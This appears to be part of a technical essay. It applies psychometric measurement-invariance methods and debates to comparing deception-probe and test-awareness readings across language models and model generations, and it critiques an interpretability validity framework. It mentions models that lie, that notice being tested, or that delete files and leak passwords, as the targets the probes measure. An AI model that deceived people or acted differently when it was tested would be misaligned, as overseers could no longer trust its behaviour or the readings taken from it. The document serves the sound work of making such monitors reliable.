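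The three methods can give different answers. The table shows an example with four follow-up questions, each with a loading of 1 in both models. The first column lists how much higher each question's average reading is in the large model, and the other columns give the estimated gap in the construct.

| Increase for each question | Partial invariance | Alignment | Approximate invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
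| 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 | No two questions agree | 0.3 or 0.6 | 0.45 |
| 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

In the first row, a gap of 0.2 explains every question except the fourth, which is off by 0.8, so the alignment penalty is √0.8 ≈ 0.89. A gap of 0.4 leaves three questions off by 0.2 and one by 0.6, which raises the penalty to 2.12. Approximate invariance penalises squared differences instead, so it favours the gap of 0.4, with a penalty of 0.48 against 0.64 for the gap of 0.2. The researcher can't tell from the four numbers which penalty is right, and has to decide whether to expect one faulty question or small faults everywhere.

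In the third row, all three methods estimate a gap of 0.7, but they would give the same estimate if the true gap were 0.2 and the large model's probe added 0.5 to every reading. Partial invariance and alignment assume that most indicators work the same way in both models, and approximate invariance assumes that the differences are small and go in both directions. A shift in all of a refitted probe's readings violates both assumptions.

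Alignment is also weaker with only two models. It looks for the largest set of groups that share a loading or intercept, so with 30 countries it can identify the few that differ, but with two models it can't identify which one is unusual. Using more models would help, but models from the same family may share a fault. Adding models can also cause a problem for partial invariance. If questions 1 to 3 are invariant between a small and a medium model, and questions 2 to 4 are invariant between the medium model and a large one, the two comparisons use different sets of questions and may not concern quite the same construct.

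Alignment may also remove real differences. *The mismeasure of culture* (2025) examined a questionnaire on how fair people in 30 countries find their social system. Alignment marked 52% of the loadings and intercepts as different and reduced the standard deviation of the country scores from 0.70 to 0.14. The scores before and after alignment correlated at only 0.44, so the order of the countries changed too. The original scores were more closely related to social mobility and quality of government than the aligned scores were, which suggests that alignment had removed some real variation. However, alignment assumes that most loadings and intercepts are about the same across groups, and in these data more than half differed.

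### A dispute among psychometricians

Psychometricians disagree about whether a failed invariance test should rule out a comparison. Leitgöb and colleagues defend the standard view that it should. In a passage that Bratt quotes, they write that invariance "simply guarantees that the measures at hand can be compared". Without it, they argue, a researcher may be comparing two different things.

Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023), in *Non-invariance?*, reply that invariance tests often fail for arithmetic reasons. If answers run from 0 to 10 and a country averages 9.5, its answers have little room to vary. Correlations between items then shrink and loadings change, even if people there understand the questions as people elsewhere do. Welzel and colleagues therefore give more weight to whether country scores relate to other variables as theory predicts, which they call nomological linkage.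 In their data, failing the invariance test made no difference to these relationships.

David Funder and Gwendolyn Gardiner also want outside criteria to decide, and fear that strict standards disadvantage researchers who collect data in several countries. *To Check or Not to Check?*, a comment on a checklist for questionnaire research, calls invariance neither necessary nor sufficient for valid measurement, because items may legitimately work differently in different groups, and an influence that shifts all items equally goes undetected.

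Bratt found a real example of an undetected shift in the European Social Survey, which measures trust in other people and in political institutions. During the COVID-19 pandemic, nine of 31 countries replaced interviews with self-completed questionnaires. Reported trust fell in those countries and recovered in the next round, but there was no such drop in the countries that kept interviewers. People probably give more socially desirable answers to an interviewer. An invariance test should ideally have detected the shift, but the alignment method flagged fewer loadings and intercepts as different in that round than in the rounds before and after it (18% for political trust, compared with 27% and 23%).

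Defenders of invariance testing have answered the critics. *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* (Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues, 2023) points out that factor models for ordered answer categories can handle averages near the end of a scale. It also argues that nomological linkage is circular, since relating country scores to an outside variable already assumes that the scores are comparable. *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias* (Fischer, Karl and colleagues, 2023) agrees that relying narrowly on factor analysis can mislead, but shows with simulations and survey data that biased scores can still produce the relationships a theory predicts.

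Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023), in *Against the Mainstream*, stood by the original argument and added a mathematical proof that differing averages on closed scales produce non-invariance. A later simulation in *The mismeasure of comparability*, a commentary on the study of system fairness, supports their opponents on correlations between country scores and outside measures. Shifted intercepts usually weakened these correlations. They inflated them when the bias ran in the same direction as the construct and suppressed them when it ran in the opposite direction.

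Bratt takes the middle position that simple averages are often good enough for describing countries, but that researchers should check them case by case. Across countries, average trust scores correlated at 0.98 or more with scores from the alignment method in every round, but over time within Belgium, the correlation for political trust was only 0.79. *Don't let MI be misunderstood* recommends treating non-invariance as a causal question about what in a group changes the answers. This approach suits language models because researchers can change the prompt, the training data or the probe and observe the effect.

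### Which arguments carry over to models

The argument about closed scales mostly doesn't apply to probes. A linear probe's reading, w·h + b, has no upper or lower limit, so a model with a high average has as much room for variation as any other. The argument does apply if researchers convert readings to probabilities or use sparse autoencoder features, which cannot go below zero. A deception feature that almost never fires in one model will have little variance there, and its loading may look different for that reason alone.

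Critics also object that dropping items changes what a questionnaire measures. This is a serious problem for a survey that has asked the same three questions for 20 years, but a researcher with a probe can write 20 new follow-up questions and run them on the same transcripts. Choosing the questions that behave alike in both models will make the result look too good, so the final test needs new transcripts. The objection still applies when a dropped question covers part of what the researcher wants to measure. For example, dropping a question about clumsy unrequested actions narrows a construct that includes them.

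As Bratt reports, Welzel and colleagues argue that most measurement error is random and cancels out in country averages. Random noise does shrink when averaged over thousands of transcripts. With a standard deviation of 0.5 and 10,000 independent transcripts, it contributes only 0.005 to the standard error of the average. But an intercept difference of 0.4 stays at 0.4, which is 80 times the remaining noise. A large sample can therefore make a biased comparison look certain.

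Another argument is that some scores are totals and need no common construct behind them. In Bratt's example, adding up the units of alcohol in beer and wine makes sense even if people who drink more beer do not drink more wine. A count of an agent's false claims, deleted files and leaked passwords could be such a total. Comparing that total across two models doesn't require equal loadings, but each type of event still has to be counted equally accurately in both. The argument doesn't apply to several readings from one deception probe, because researchers intend all of them to reflect the same construct.

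Outside criteria are much harder to use with two models than with 30 countries. Any two points fit a straight line, so a higher average reading in the model that lies more often proves very little. Correlations within each model are more informative, but they cannot show whether the intercepts differ.

A study of many models could relate average readings to verified rates of lying, but the defenders' warning about bias would then apply. Suppose four models have true averages of 1, 2, 3 and 4 on the construct and outside scores of 2, 1, 4 and 3, which gives a correlation of 0.6. If the probe's intercept rises by one unit for each point of the outside score, the average readings become 3, 3, 7 and 7 and the correlation rises to 0.89, so the biased probe would appear to be better than an unbiased one.

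*The mismeasure of culture* traces invariance testing to concerns about fairness in selecting individuals, such as for jobs or university places, and argues that those concerns rarely apply to comparisons of whole societies. But flagging a transcript for review is a decision about an individual case, so even by the paper's reasoning, invariance matters when a developer reuses a threshold.

### The Mechanistic Validity criteria

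Mechanistic Validity makes the only explicit proposal for how much invariance a comparison needs in interpretability. Its criterion M2 requires a transferred classifier only to beat chance. M2 also includes a test across prompt templates, which are different sentence structures for the same task. An instrument passes if an analysis of variance finds no significant difference between the templates' average scores (p > 0.05). This makes the test easier to pass with a small sample. If two templates differ by 0.2 standard deviations, a comparison with 20 prompts each will usually find no significant difference, while one with 1,000 each will almost certainly find one. To its credit, the framework rules out general claims about different architectures if nobody has tested invariance.

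Mechanistic Validity's *F07 — Measurement Invariance* concerns circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular task, and a score for how faithfully a circuit reproduces the whole model's behaviour. It defines configural, metric and scalar invariance in the usual way, but in practice it mainly tests whether circuits keep the same ranking under different conditions. It treats a rank correlation above 0.9 as strong invariance and considers comparisons between groups valid at that level. Between 0.7 and 0.9, it accepts only comparisons of order, and below 0.7 it considers invariance to have failed. It separately checks for differential item functioning, which it treats as substantial if it affects more than 20% of items.

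The 0.9 rule would accept probes that are clearly not invariant. For example, five transcripts could have the same construct values in both models, even though the loading is 1 and the intercept is 0 in the small model, while the loading is 2 and the intercept is 1 in the large model.

| Construct value | Reading, small model | Reading, large model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
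| 1.5 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 |

The rank correlation between the two models' readings is exactly 1, but the average reading is 1 in the small model and 3 in the large one, and a threshold of 1.2 flags two transcripts in the small model and four in the large one. Differential item functioning analysis could reveal this shift, but only if the matching score does not contain the same shift.

The rule can also reject a sound probe. Suppose the loadings, intercepts and construct values are identical in both models, but the construct explains only 60% of the variance in the readings. If the noise is independent and everything is normally distributed, the rank correlation between the two models' readings is about 0.58, so the probe would fail.

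With few items, the cut-offs are also very coarse. Swapping two neighbours in a ranking of five lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.9, so only a perfect match would exceed 0.9. A rank correlation is a reasonable test when the only question is whether both models put the same cases in the same order. Comparing averages or reusing a threshold requires estimates of the loadings and intercepts.

### From one model generation to the next

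A developer may want to know whether a new model is more deceptive, or more aware of being tested, than the one it replaces. The assumptions needed to compare the two models' readings depend on how the developer obtains those readings. If the new model is the old network with further training, the developer can copy the old probe, keeping w and b the same. The developer then assumes that training has not changed how strongly the construct moves the activations along w, or where they lie when the construct is absent. If the new model is a different network, the developer has to refit or transfer the probe, or train a new dictionary for sparse autoencoder features, and assume that this step has left the units and the zero point unchanged. Equalising false alarms corrects for a constant shift, with the limits described earlier.

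The two models' own transcripts add another difference, because a new model writes different text. Running both sets of transcripts through both models separates the effect of the text from the effect of the network that reads it. The average readings might look like this:

| | Old model's transcripts | New model's transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Run through the old model | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Run through the new model | 1.2 | 1.5 |

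Comparing each model on its own transcripts would show a rise from 0.8 to 1.5. The change of text accounts for 0.3 of the rise and the change of network for 0.4. The 0.4 could mean that the new model detects more signs of a test in the same text, or that its probe has a higher intercept. If transcripts with no sign of a test also score 0.4 higher in the new model, a higher intercept is the more likely explanation. The method works less well for lies, because a false statement written by one model may not contradict what the other represents as true.
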